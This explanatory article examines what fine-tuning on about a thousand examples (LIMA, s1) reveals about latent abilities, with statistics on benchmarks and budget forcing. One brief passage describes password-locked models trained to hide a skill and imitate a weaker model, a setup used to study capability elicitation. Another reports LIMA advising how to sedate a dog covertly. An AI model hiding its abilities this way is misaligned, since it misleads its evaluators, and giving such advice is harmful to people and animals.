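# What fine-tuning on about a thousand examples shows about abilities already in language models

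## What is supervised fine-tuning, and when is an ability called latent?

In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a language model that has already been trained on a large body of text and train it further on prompts paired with good responses. This turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions and carries out requests. Some of these datasets are very large. FLAN, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) uses as an illustration, has 15 million examples from 1,836 tasks.

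In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples, and human judges often rated its answers as highly as those of commercial assistants. In 2025, s1 and LIMO reported similar results for mathematical reasoning with a thousand examples or fewer. All three groups concluded that pretraining had already supplied most of the ability and that the examples mainly brought it out. Whether the results support that conclusion depends on what fine-tuning does to a model, how the groups measured the results, and what it means for a model to have an ability that it does not show.

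### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. During pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in the text. Nobody has to label anything, because the right answer is already in the text. The resulting network is called a base model.

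A base model has no particular tendency to follow instructions. In an example from Xiao and Zhu, a prompt asks for a three-sentence summary of an article on daylight saving time. A base model would probably continue the article instead. An instruct model has had further training to follow such requests.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same machinery as pretraining with one change. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the example response. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

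L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

that is, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of the response, added up over the response. A token to which the model gave probability 1/2 adds 0.69 to the loss, which is one bit. A token at 1/100 adds 4.6. The tokens of the prompt add nothing, so the model gets no training in writing prompts. Nothing in the formula refers to truth or helpfulness either. It rewards closeness to the example response, whatever that response is like.

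An epoch is one pass through all the examples. Zhou and colleagues trained for 15 epochs in batches of 32 examples, or about 470 updates of the weights.

LIMA's training set is tiny compared with the data used in pretraining. Its base model was the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion weights, which Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, pretrained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. LIMA's training set has roughly 750,000 tokens, so pretraining used about 1.9 million times as many. Zhou and colleagues picked their final model from between the fifth and tenth epochs. Even ten passes through the training set make only 7.5 million tokens, and pretraining still used about 190,000 times as many.

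The pretraining text also contained a lot of the same kind of material. About 2% of LLaMA's 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 28 billion, came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites that also supplied 400 of LIMA's examples. So the base model had already trained on tens of thousands of times more question-and-answer text than LIMA's whole training set contains, though it was mixed in with everything else.

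### Changing all the weights or a few

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change, which takes a great deal of memory for a large model. Many groups instead train a small add-on, usually by low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). The original weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns, stays frozen. Training adjusts only two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), where the rank r is small, and the network computes with W + BA in place of W. A square matrix in GPT-3, 12,288 on a side, holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A at r = 4 hold about 98,000 in total. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. Across the whole of GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and matched or beat full fine-tuning on the paper's tests.

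How well LoRA performs relative to full fine-tuning depends on the amount of data, so this is only limited evidence that fine-tuning adds little to a model. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if the add-on covers all layers of the network, but falls behind once the data exceed what the add-on can hold. Consistent with this, *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) found that none of the LoRA variants surpassed full fine-tuning on 350,000 worked solutions in mathematics, programming and science. Even when the two methods perform equally well, they may change the network differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that they leave weight matrices with very different structure, so a finding about what LoRA alters in a model may not hold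 for full fine-tuning.

### Chains of thought and where they come from

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps, in ordinary language, that a model writes before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to write these steps by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The sample answer first gives the number of balls in the cans, 6, and then adds the original 5. With this kind of prompt, the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores on a set of school word problems, without any change to their weights. Small models did not improve, and the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical.

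In two of that study's controls, performance stayed about where it had been without any chain of thought. In one, the prompt led the model to write a row of dots instead of the reasoning steps. In the other, the reasoning came after the answer. So neither extra computation nor a reminder of relevant facts explains the gain; the model has to write the steps in words before it answers. Later work dropped the worked examples. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the instruction "Let's think step by step" alone can prompt a chain of thought.

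The 2025 studies concern long chains of thought. *Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a short chain of thought as a limited number of steps, each leading to the next, with no step visited twice. A long one has far more steps, can branch into several approaches from a single point, and can return to an earlier step to check or replace it. It reads like someone's rough work on a hard problem, including doubts and false starts. The paper also reports that some researchers, from work on prompting and on how models select their output, had come to believe that pretraining already embeds chains of thought and that they only need activating.

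Developers can fine-tune a model on such solutions as well as prompt for them. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which the response y consists of the reasoning followed by the final answer, and the loss covers both. The written solutions, called reasoning traces, typically come from a stronger model, the teacher. The weaker model is trained to predict the teacher's trace token by token.

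Reasoning takes up nearly all of a trace, so nearly all of the loss comes from the solution steps and very little from the answer. The number of examples can also be misleading, since a thousand traces of 5,000 tokens each would make 5 million tokens, more than six times the size of LIMA's set. The teacher may also have abilities that the student didn't gain in pretraining, so if the student improves, some of the improvement could come from the teacher.

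### The tests, and how much chance there is in a score

The experiments use a few standard tests. The last column of the table gives the standard error of a score of 50%, a measure of how much the score typically varies by chance alone.

| Test | Contents | Questions | Standard error at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | The 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students; every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 | 30 | 9.1 points |
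| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics | 198 | 3.6 points |
| MATH500 | A sample from MATH, a large set of school competition problems | 500 | 2.2 points |
| IFEval | Requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words | 541 | 2.1 points |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems, the set on which Wei and colleagues saw scores double | 1,319 | 1.4 points |

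For a sense of scale, Touvron and colleagues report that LIMA's base model solved 50.9% of GSM8K and 10.6% of MATH.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. If a test's n problems are drawn at random from a large pool of similar ones, and the model solves a problem from that pool with probability p, the score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). AIME24 has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. With p = 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or about 9 points. A 95% range extends roughly twice that in each direction, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 32% to 68%.

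Comparing two models adds uncertainty, because both scores carry error. If the errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 13 points. In practice it is somewhat smaller, because both models face the same problems and tend to fail on the same hard ones. Many groups average over repeated attempts, which removes the chance variation between attempts but not the variation from which 30 problems the contest happened to include. A rise from 10% to 60% on AIME24 is far too large to be chance, but a five-point gap between two fine-tuned models is very weak evidence that one is better.

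### Latent abilities and the inference to them

A latent ability is one that a model does not show by default but does show after an intervention too small to have taught it. In the clearest cases, researchers hide the ability deliberately. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes models trained to display a skill only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Because the researchers built the models this way, they know the skill is present even when a model looks incompetent without the password. Latent abilities also arise unplanned. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn latent abilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

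Researchers disagree about how small an intervention must be for the ability it brings out to count as latent. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), an ability is latent if prompting or steering (altering the network's internal activity while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if it takes explicit training. By that definition, an ability that appears only after fine-tuning was absent before, however few examples were used. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts fine-tuning as a way of bringing out latent abilities, and its experiments give some support for this. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. A hundred 32-bit weights hold only 400 bytes, which leaves hardly any room for a new skill. Fine-tuning every weight on a thousand examples limits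 what the model can learn much less.

The argument from small datasets to latent abilities runs roughly as follows:

1. Before fine-tuning, the model does not show the ability.
2. After fine-tuning on about a thousand examples, it does.
3. So few examples could not have taught the ability to a model that lacked it.
4. Therefore the ability was already in the model.

The experiments establish the first two claims, but the conclusion also requires the third, which usually goes unstated. Zhou and colleagues argue a little differently. They start from what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that later training teaches which format to use with users. They infer that a small set of examples should be enough, and they take LIMA's success as strong support for the hypothesis. But a correct prediction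 supports a hypothesis only to the extent that rival hypotheses predict something else. The obvious rival, that a thousand good examples can teach quite a lot, also predicts LIMA's success, so their argument still depends on the third claim.

It seems safe to say that fine-tuning on about a thousand examples supplies little of a model's factual knowledge. Thinking Machines point out that the total loss over the first epoch is an upper bound on the information needed to memorise a dataset, and that this loss is usually around one bit per token. LIMA's training set would then contain at most about 750,000 bits, or 94 kilobytes. A model that can afterwards plan trips and speculate about alternate history must have learned most of its geography and history elsewhere.

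Procedures are harder to classify as latent or newly learned. The rule "put your result back into the equation before you answer" is short enough that a thousand demonstrations might well teach it to a model that could do each part but had never put the parts together. It is not obvious whether fine-tuning would then have taught the ability or brought it out. A language model gives some probability to any text, so the fact that it could have produced such a solution before fine-tuning doesn't show that the ability was latent. Xiao and Zhu suggest that pretraining teaches a model to generate correct responses without giving them high probability, and that fine-tuning raises that probability. This is plausible, but it leaves open how low the probability can be before the ability counts as missing.

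Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, show how even one example can make a large difference. Suppose a model might apply any of m equally likely rules to a task. Its uncertainty is log₂ m bits, or 10 bits for 1,024 rules, and an example that fits only one rule removes all of it. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reply "4", "A simple addition problem", or "2 × 2", and a single demonstration can show which kind of reply the user wants. This is a good account of how examples could bring out an ability, but it assumes that the right rule is already on a short list of candidates, which is what the small-dataset studies set out to show.

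Donoway and colleagues add that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before fine-tuning, and that models learn the format of an answer much faster than they learn to get it right. If a grading program accepts only replies of the form "The answer is X", a base model may score zero on sums it can do, and fine-tuning on a few examples will then appear to have taught it arithmetic. Comparing scores before and after fine-tuning is therefore not enough to tell whether an ability was latent or absent. That requires experiments that vary the number of examples, their content or the underlying model.

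## How did LIMA make an assistant from 1,000 examples?

Before LIMA, developers usually made assistants with far more data. Some gathered as many different tasks as they could. *The Flan Collection* (2023), which describes the FLAN dataset, reports that models kept improving on tasks outside the training set as the number of training tasks grew, with scores rising in proportion to its logarithm. Others relied on human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI first made InstructGPT by supervised fine-tuning on about 12,700 prompts. Labellers then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts adjusted the assistant so that the reward model gave its answers high scores.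 This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, left out the human feedback and cut the supervised examples to 1,000. They wanted to find out how much of an assistant's ability comes from pretraining and how much from what developers do afterwards.

### The hypothesis and its corollary

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during ...", and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here means training a model to behave as an assistant. A base model given a question might continue with a good answer, with three more questions, or with a complaint that the question belongs in another forum. On this view, fine-tuning only has to teach the model to respond with the good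 answer.

Zhou and colleagues infer from this hypothesis that a "rather small set of examples" should be enough. They don't quantify "almost entirely" or "rather small", so it is hard to say what result would have counted against the hypothesis. If 1,000 examples had failed and 5,000 had worked, 5,000 would still have been small next to the millions in FLAN.

### Choosing the examples

The dataset was also designed around the hypothesis, with the aim of making the prompts as varied as possible while keeping every response in the style of a helpful assistant.

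| Source | Examples | Average prompt (tokens) | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 |
| Reddit, r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 34 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 236 | 92 |
| Written by the authors | 200 | 40 | 334 |

Stack Exchange had 179 communities, each on its own topic. The team discarded five niche ones and split the rest into 75 on science and technology and 99 on everything else. They sampled with a temperature of 3, which reduces the effect of community size. Under the usual formula, a community a thousand times larger than another would supply only ten times as many questions. Within each community they took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, and the top answer to each if it had a score of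 at least 10. An automatic filter then removed answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers. It also stripped links and images but kept lists and code blocks.

For wikiHow, a site of how-to guides, the team picked a category at random and then an article within it. The title became the prompt and the article became the response, with "This article" changed to "The following answer". Reddit's most popular answers tend to be jokes, so the team picked 150 stories and poems by hand from a forum where users write fiction on request.

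The authors wrote another 200 prompts and answers themselves. Many of these answers acknowledge the question before answering it, a format that improved results in early trials. Thirteen of the prompts were toxic or malicious, and their answers decline in part or in full and explain why. The last 50 examples came from Super-Natural Instructions, a large collection of language tasks, with one example from each of 50 tasks such as summarising and paraphrasing.

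The averages in the table imply that wikiHow articles, a fifth of the examples, supplied more than half of the response tokens. The authors' own answers supplied about a tenth. So most of the text LIMA learned to imitate was ordinary web writing that suited an assistant after light editing. This fits the idea that pretraining had already covered the material. The result therefore also depended on years of voting and moderation by users of the source websites, which the count of 1,000 examples doesn't include.

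### Training, and picking a checkpoint by hand

Before training LLaMA on these examples, Zhou and colleagues added a new token to mark the end of each speaker's turn, so that the model could learn where to stop. They cut texts off at 2,048 tokens. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell steadily from 0.00001 to 0.000001 over the 15 epochs. They used dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network's activity during training and makes it harder for the model to memorise a small dataset. The dropout rate rose from zero at the bottom layer to 0.3 at the top.

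Developers often decide when to stop training by tracking perplexity on text the model has not trained on. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. LIMA's perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose during training, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but the quality of its answers, as graded by ChatGPT, rose too. The team therefore compared checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, by reading their answers to 50 development prompts instead of using perplexity.

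LIMA became worse at predicting answers that real people had written while it became a better assistant. This would make sense if training was narrowing the model to one style, and it is some evidence that LIMA was not simply getting better at modelling good answers in general. Human judgment also entered the process twice, once in choosing the examples and again in choosing the model.

### The comparison with other assistants

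The test set had 300 prompts, 70 from r/AskReddit and 230 written by a second group of the authors. The two groups were meant to work separately, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that significant contact beforehand left the groups with some shared assumptions. The test prompts may therefore resemble the training data more than a stranger's questions would.

Each model wrote one response per prompt. Crowd workers saw LIMA's response next to another model's and chose the better one, or marked neither as significantly better. GPT-4 then made the same comparisons with the same instructions. The other models' responses date from April 2023, so the results don't apply to later models with the same names. DaVinci003 was an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Alpaca 65B was the team's reproduction of Alpaca, made by fine-tuning the same LLaMA model on 52,000 examples.

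| Opponent | Crowd workers: LIMA wins / tie / loses | GPT-4 as judge: LIMA wins / tie / loses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% / 25% / 57% | 19% / 15% / 66% |
| Claude | 24% / 22% / 54% | 14% / 23% / 63% |
| Bard | 33% / 25% / 42% | 27% / 26% / 47% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% / 21% / 35% | 54% / 23% / 23% |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% / 21% / 26% | 64% / 19% / 17% |

According to the paper's abstract, LIMA's responses were equal to or preferred over GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. These figures include ties as well as wins. Against GPT-4, LIMA won 18% of cases, tied 25% and lost 57%. Counted the same way, GPT-4's responses were equal to or preferred over LIMA's in 82% of cases, and Bard's in 67%.

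LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 is less certain than the 65% figure suggests. Excluding ties, LIMA won about 132 of 237 comparisons, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. GPT-4's judgments favour LIMA much more clearly. LIMA's lead over Alpaca is too large to put down to chance with either judge.

The team measured how often the judges agreed on 50 shared comparisons, giving one point for a match and half a point if only one of the two judges marked a tie. Pairs of crowd workers scored 82%, and a crowd worker and GPT-4 scored 78%. Two judges picking at random among the three options (either response or a tie) would score 56%, so the judges agreed more than chance would predict but still disagreed often.

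Only the comparison with Alpaca holds the base model fixed. LIMA's losses to GPT-4 could reflect weaker pretraining rather than too few examples, and its advantage over DaVinci003 could reflect stronger pretraining. Even the Alpaca result doesn't isolate the number of examples, because Alpaca's training answers came from a language model and LIMA's mostly from people. The datasets also affect answer length. In *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024), a smaller Llama model fine-tuned on LIMA's dataset gave answers more than twice as long as the same model fine-tuned on Alpaca's. The Alpaca comparison still shows that 52,000 examples are not automatically better than 1,000.

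### How good were the answers?

Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated 25 as excellent, 19 as meeting the prompt's requirements, and 6 as failing. With such a small sample, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 24%.

Of those 50 prompts, 43 had a training example in a related format, such as advice or letter writing. To test LIMA on unfamiliar requests, the researchers added 13 more prompts to the 7 that had no such example. They graded 45% of the answers to these 20 prompts as excellent, 35% as passes and 20% as fails. One prompt asked for a stand-up routine in the style of George Carlin about a Californian power company, and LIMA wrote a passable one. When asked to order a pizza, LIMA gave instructions for using the restaurant's website, with a placeholder instead of a link, and explained that it could not place the order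 without the user's credit card details.

These requests were unfamiliar only compared with the 1,000 examples. The pretraining text surely contained comedy routines, probably including some by Carlin. So the result supports the view that LIMA drew on pretraining for the content, but it can't show that LIMA would manage a kind of task missing from both the examples and pretraining.

The 13 refusals in the training set had a more limited effect. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent and 18 of the other 20. It was more likely to respond unsafely when the malicious intent was only implied. It refused to give a celebrity's address, but when a user wanted something to slip into a barking dog's food that would "look natural", it recommended a sedating antihistamine and gave guidelines for using it. Recognising implied malice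 takes more than knowing the format of a refusal, and 13 examples evidently did not bring out that ability reliably.

### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out which features of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on several different datasets. Each dataset had at least 2,000 examples, because training this smaller model on 1,000 was less stable. Each model answered every test prompt five times, and ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

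| Training set (2,000 examples) | Prompts | Responses | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, filtered | Varied | Good | 3.83 |
| wikiHow | All "how to" questions | Good | 3.49 |
| Stack Exchange, unfiltered | Varied | Mixed | 3.33 |

The LIMA paper attributes the gap between filtered Stack Exchange and wikiHow to the diversity of the prompts, though it notes that the sites may differ in other ways. Its evidence that quality matters is the 0.5-point gap between filtered and unfiltered Stack Exchange. But the filter also selects for style and length, and the grading scale rewards both. An answer that is relevant, clear and complete but short on detail gets a 3, and a 6 requires headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A model trained on longer, tidier answers would score higher on this scale even if its answers were no more accurate.

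To test the effect of quantity, the team trained models on 2,000 to 32,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples, doubling the number each time, and ChatGPT's grades of the results stayed roughly level. They conclude that adding examples does not help unless the prompts also become more diverse. The experiment supports a slightly narrower conclusion, since all the data came from one source and ChatGPT's grades were the only measure.

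Three months later, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) got a different result in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*. Five of the eight had also worked on LIMA. The team took passages from the web, had a model write an instruction that each passage would answer, and kept only the pairs that the model rated highly. As they added more of these pairs, a 7-billion-weight LLaMA won a growing share of comparisons against DaVinci003. Adding unselected pairs brought no improvement. They also fitted the win rate w to the number of examples N with the formula w = α log N + C, where a larger α means that extra data helps more. They estimated α at 6.95 for their own data, 2.86 for LIMA's and 0.22 for FLAN. The plateau at 2,000 examples therefore seems to come partly from the Stack Exchange data and the way ChatGPT graded the answers, and not from a general limit on what more examples can do.

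### Thirty dialogues and six layouts

None of LIMA's 1,000 examples had more than one exchange. In ten live conversations, the model often referred back correctly to earlier messages, but in six of them it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then wrote 10 dialogues, adapted another 20 from comment threads on Stack Exchange, and fine-tuned the base model again on all 1,030 examples. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. The researchers judged the new model significantly better in seven whole conversations and tied in three.

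Early versions of LIMA struggled with requests for a particular layout, such as a summary in bullet points. The team then added six examples with layout requirements, including a product page with set headings. After this, the model could write a marketing plan with five specified sections, though its training data contained no marketing plans. The paper shows two before-and-after pairs of responses but gives no scores for this test.

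These two results are stronger evidence for latent abilities than the main comparison, because 30 dialogues, let alone six layouts, are much less likely to have taught a skill from nothing. The original LIMA could already hold a conversation to some extent, and the pretraining text included many comment threads. Fine-tuning on 1,000 single exchanges may also have made the model worse at conversation, in which case the 30 dialogues partly repaired that damage. The paper has no test of the base model's conversation that would settle this.

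A judge comparing two fluent answers by overall impression can easily miss a factual error. In one of the printed conversations, the original LIMA is asked for an essay about watching the Moon landing. It mentions Neil Armstrong's first step, but a few sentences later it has Buzz Aldrin step out before him.

### Stated limits and later scores

Zhou and colleagues name two main limitations. Writing and choosing such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up. LIMA is also less robust than a commercial product, because unlucky sampling or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak answer.

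Meta's own chat model, released two months later, used much more data. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the developers set aside millions of third-party examples in favour of fewer, better ones, an approach they describe as similar in spirit to LIMA's. They stopped at 27,540 examples. They found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the human annotators', and moved their effort to human feedback, collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons between answers.

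Later groups tested LIMA, or new models trained on its data, on standard chat benchmarks. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model, originally DaVinci003. Li and colleagues report a win rate of 62.7% for LIMA, close to the 65.5% that GPT-4's verdicts in the original study give if each tie counts as half a win. On AlpacaEval, ChatGPT scored 89.4% and GPT-4 scored 95.3%. Guanaco, trained from the same LLaMA model on 9,000 examples of human-written conversation, scored 71.8%.

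The gap was wider on a smaller base model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) report in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* that the 13-billion-weight LLaMA won 42.0% of its AlpacaEval comparisons when trained on LIMA's data, against 77.1% when trained on 6,000 examples they had selected automatically. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades multi-turn conversations from 1 to 10, the scores were 4.29 and 6.46. Even a model trained on 6,000 examples drawn at random from a pool they considered lower in quality scored 4.93. LIMA's data contains few dialogues, which may explain part of the gap.

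Zhao and colleagues compared fine-tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples with fine-tuning on Alpaca's 52,000, using three newer base models. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares each model's answers with those of the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo, so all the win rates are low.

| Base model | AlpacaEval 2.0: LIMA data | AlpacaEval 2.0: Alpaca data | MT-Bench: LIMA data | MT-Bench: Alpaca data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
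| Llama-2-7B | 2.74% | 2.74% | 3.95 | 3.74 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.64% | 3.90% | 5.18 | 5.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.76% | 3.42% | 6.18 | 5.35 |

LIMA's data did at least as well in five of the six comparisons, so the original result against Alpaca mostly holds up. But such careful curation may not have been necessary. When used to fine-tune Llama-2-7B, the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca's dataset beat LIMA's examples 46.3% to 28.3%, with the rest ties.

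These results all rely on judgments of open-ended answers. Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *LIMIT*, added benchmarks with fixed correct answers. They fine-tuned MPT, a model with 30 billion weights, on LIMA's data and, separately, on 56,200 examples that included many reading-comprehension and mathematics questions. GPT-4 preferred the LIMA version's answers to the other version's 60.7% of the time, but the LIMA version did worse on the benchmarks, especially in reading comprehension. Having fewer examples did not cause this gap, because training on a random 1,000 of the 56,200 gave benchmark results that matched those from the full set. GPT-4 preferred the LIMA version to this smaller-set version 79.5% of the time. In each case, a thousand examples were enough to improve the model at the kind of task they contained, and training on a mixture of 1,000 from each source produced good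 results on both kinds of test.

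## How did s1 get long reasoning from 1,000 examples?

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Its scores rose steadily as it used more computation per question, an effect called test-time scaling. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning but did not publish the method. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (January 2025) looked for the simplest way to reproduce both the reasoning and the scaling. They fine-tuned a model on 1,000 reasoning traces, then used budget forcing to control the length of its reasoning. Budget forcing does not change the model's weights, so only the gain from fine-tuning is evidence of what 1,000 examples can do.

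### From 59,029 questions to 1,000

The team started with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. More than half came from NuminaMATH, a collection of mathematics problems from websites. The rest included science olympiad problems, questions from standardised tests such as the SAT, and AIME problems from 1983 to 2021. The team also added 182 probability questions from Stanford's qualifying exams for statistics PhD students, and 23 brain-teasers of the kind trading firms use in interviews. Gemini Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model, wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for every question. To keep test material out, the team checked for eight-word overlaps with AIME24, MATH500 and GPQA Diamond.

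| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Initial pool | 59,029 |
| Remove questions that caused errors in Google's interface | 54,116 |
| Remove questions with formatting faults, such as references to missing images | 51,581 |
| Remove questions that either of two Qwen models solved | 24,496 |
| Draw questions from across subject domains | 1,000 |

To filter for difficulty, the team had two of Alibaba's models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, attempt every question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the attempts against a reference solution. The team removed any question that either model answered correctly, which eliminated just over half of them. Because the team planned to fine-tune the 32B model, the filter left only questions that the model to be trained had answered incorrectly.

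For diversity, Claude sorted the remaining questions by the Mathematics Subject Classification, which also covers parts of physics, biology and economics. Until the set was full, a program repeatedly picked a domain at random, with every domain equally likely, and drew one question from it. It favoured questions with longer traces, on the assumption that harder problems need more thinking. The finished dataset, s1K, covers 50 domains. The team took 384 of its questions directly from the pool of 51,581, out of datasets it considered good enough already, so only the other 616 had to pass the difficulty filter.

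The s1 team graded the traces in s1K and found that only 53.6% reach a correct answer, but the model was trained on all of them. Yang (2026), in *Continually self-improving AI*, a dissertation by one of the study's lead authors, takes this as a sign that fine-tuning teaches patterns of reasoning rather than correct answers. That is plausible, since a trace can contain many sound steps and still end in a mistake. But the model's success doesn't show that the errors were harmless. Showing that would require a comparison with a model trained on correct traces for equally hard questions.

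### What fine-tuning added, and what budget forcing added

Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on s1K for five epochs, or 315 updates of about 16 examples each. This took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None added | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
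| s1 without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| r1-distill | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (the teacher) | Not disclosed | 60.0% | – | – |
| o1-preview | Not disclosed | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

Most of s1's improvement came from fine-tuning. On AIME24, fine-tuning raised the number of solved problems from 8 to 15, and budget forcing added 2 more. On MATH500, fine-tuning added 43 correct answers and budget forcing added 2. On GPQA Diamond, fine-tuning added 15 and budget forcing added 6.

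The AIME24 gain is the largest in percentage points, but the MATH500 gain is more certain. If we treat the errors in the scores before and after fine-tuning as independent, the 8.6-point rise on MATH500 is about four times its standard error, while the 23.3-point rise on AIME24 is only about twice its standard error. The AIME24 starting score is also uncertain, because Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, measured 13.3% for the same Qwen model with a different prompt.

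The paper's abstract reports that s1 beat o1-preview on competition mathematics by "up to 27%", which is a relative figure. On AIME24, s1 with budget forcing scored 12.1 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance on a test of 30 problems. On GPQA Diamond, o1-preview scored 13.7 points higher than s1.

s1 also did not match the models with the most training data. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made r1-distill by supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples from its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. r1-distill scored 22.6 points higher on AIME24 than s1 did without budget forcing. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could ever reach that level.

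### How budget forcing works

Models like s1 write their reasoning, then a marker that ends the thinking, then the answer. Budget forcing controls when that marker appears. To shorten the thinking, a program waits until the reasoning reaches a set length, then inserts the marker and the words "Final Answer:", so the model has to answer with what it has worked out so far. To prolong the thinking, the program blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait" to the reasoning, and the model continues.

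The paper illustrates this with the question of how many r's are in "raspberry". The model went through the word letter by letter but skipped one of the two adjacent r's and arrived at 2. When it would have stopped, the program added "Wait", and the model reread the question, spelled the word out again and corrected its answer to 3. "Wait" gives no information about the right answer, although it hints that something may be wrong.

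Muennighoff and colleagues compared budget forcing with other ways of controlling length. For each method they ran AIME24 at several settings and recorded the accuracy f(a) at an average of a thinking tokens. They then calculated three measures:

- Control is the share of runs in which the number of thinking tokens stayed within the prescribed limits.
- Scaling is the average of (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a) over all pairs of runs with b larger than a. It is positive if accuracy tends to rise with longer thinking.
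- Performance is the highest accuracy in any of the runs.

Suppose a model scores 30% with 2,000 thinking tokens, 40% with 4,000 and 42% with 8,000. The slope is 5 points per thousand tokens between the first two results, 0.5 between the last two, and 2 between the first and last. Scaling is the average of these slopes, 2.5. Most of that comes from the increase from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, where the short limit was lowering the score.

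| Method | Control | Scaling | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 15 | 56.7% |
| Stating a token limit in the prompt | 40% | −24 | 40.0% |
| Stating a limit on the number of steps | 60% | 3 | 36.7% |
| Asking for short or long thinking | 50% | 25 | 36.7% |
| Resampling until the trace is short enough | 100% | −35 | 40.0% |

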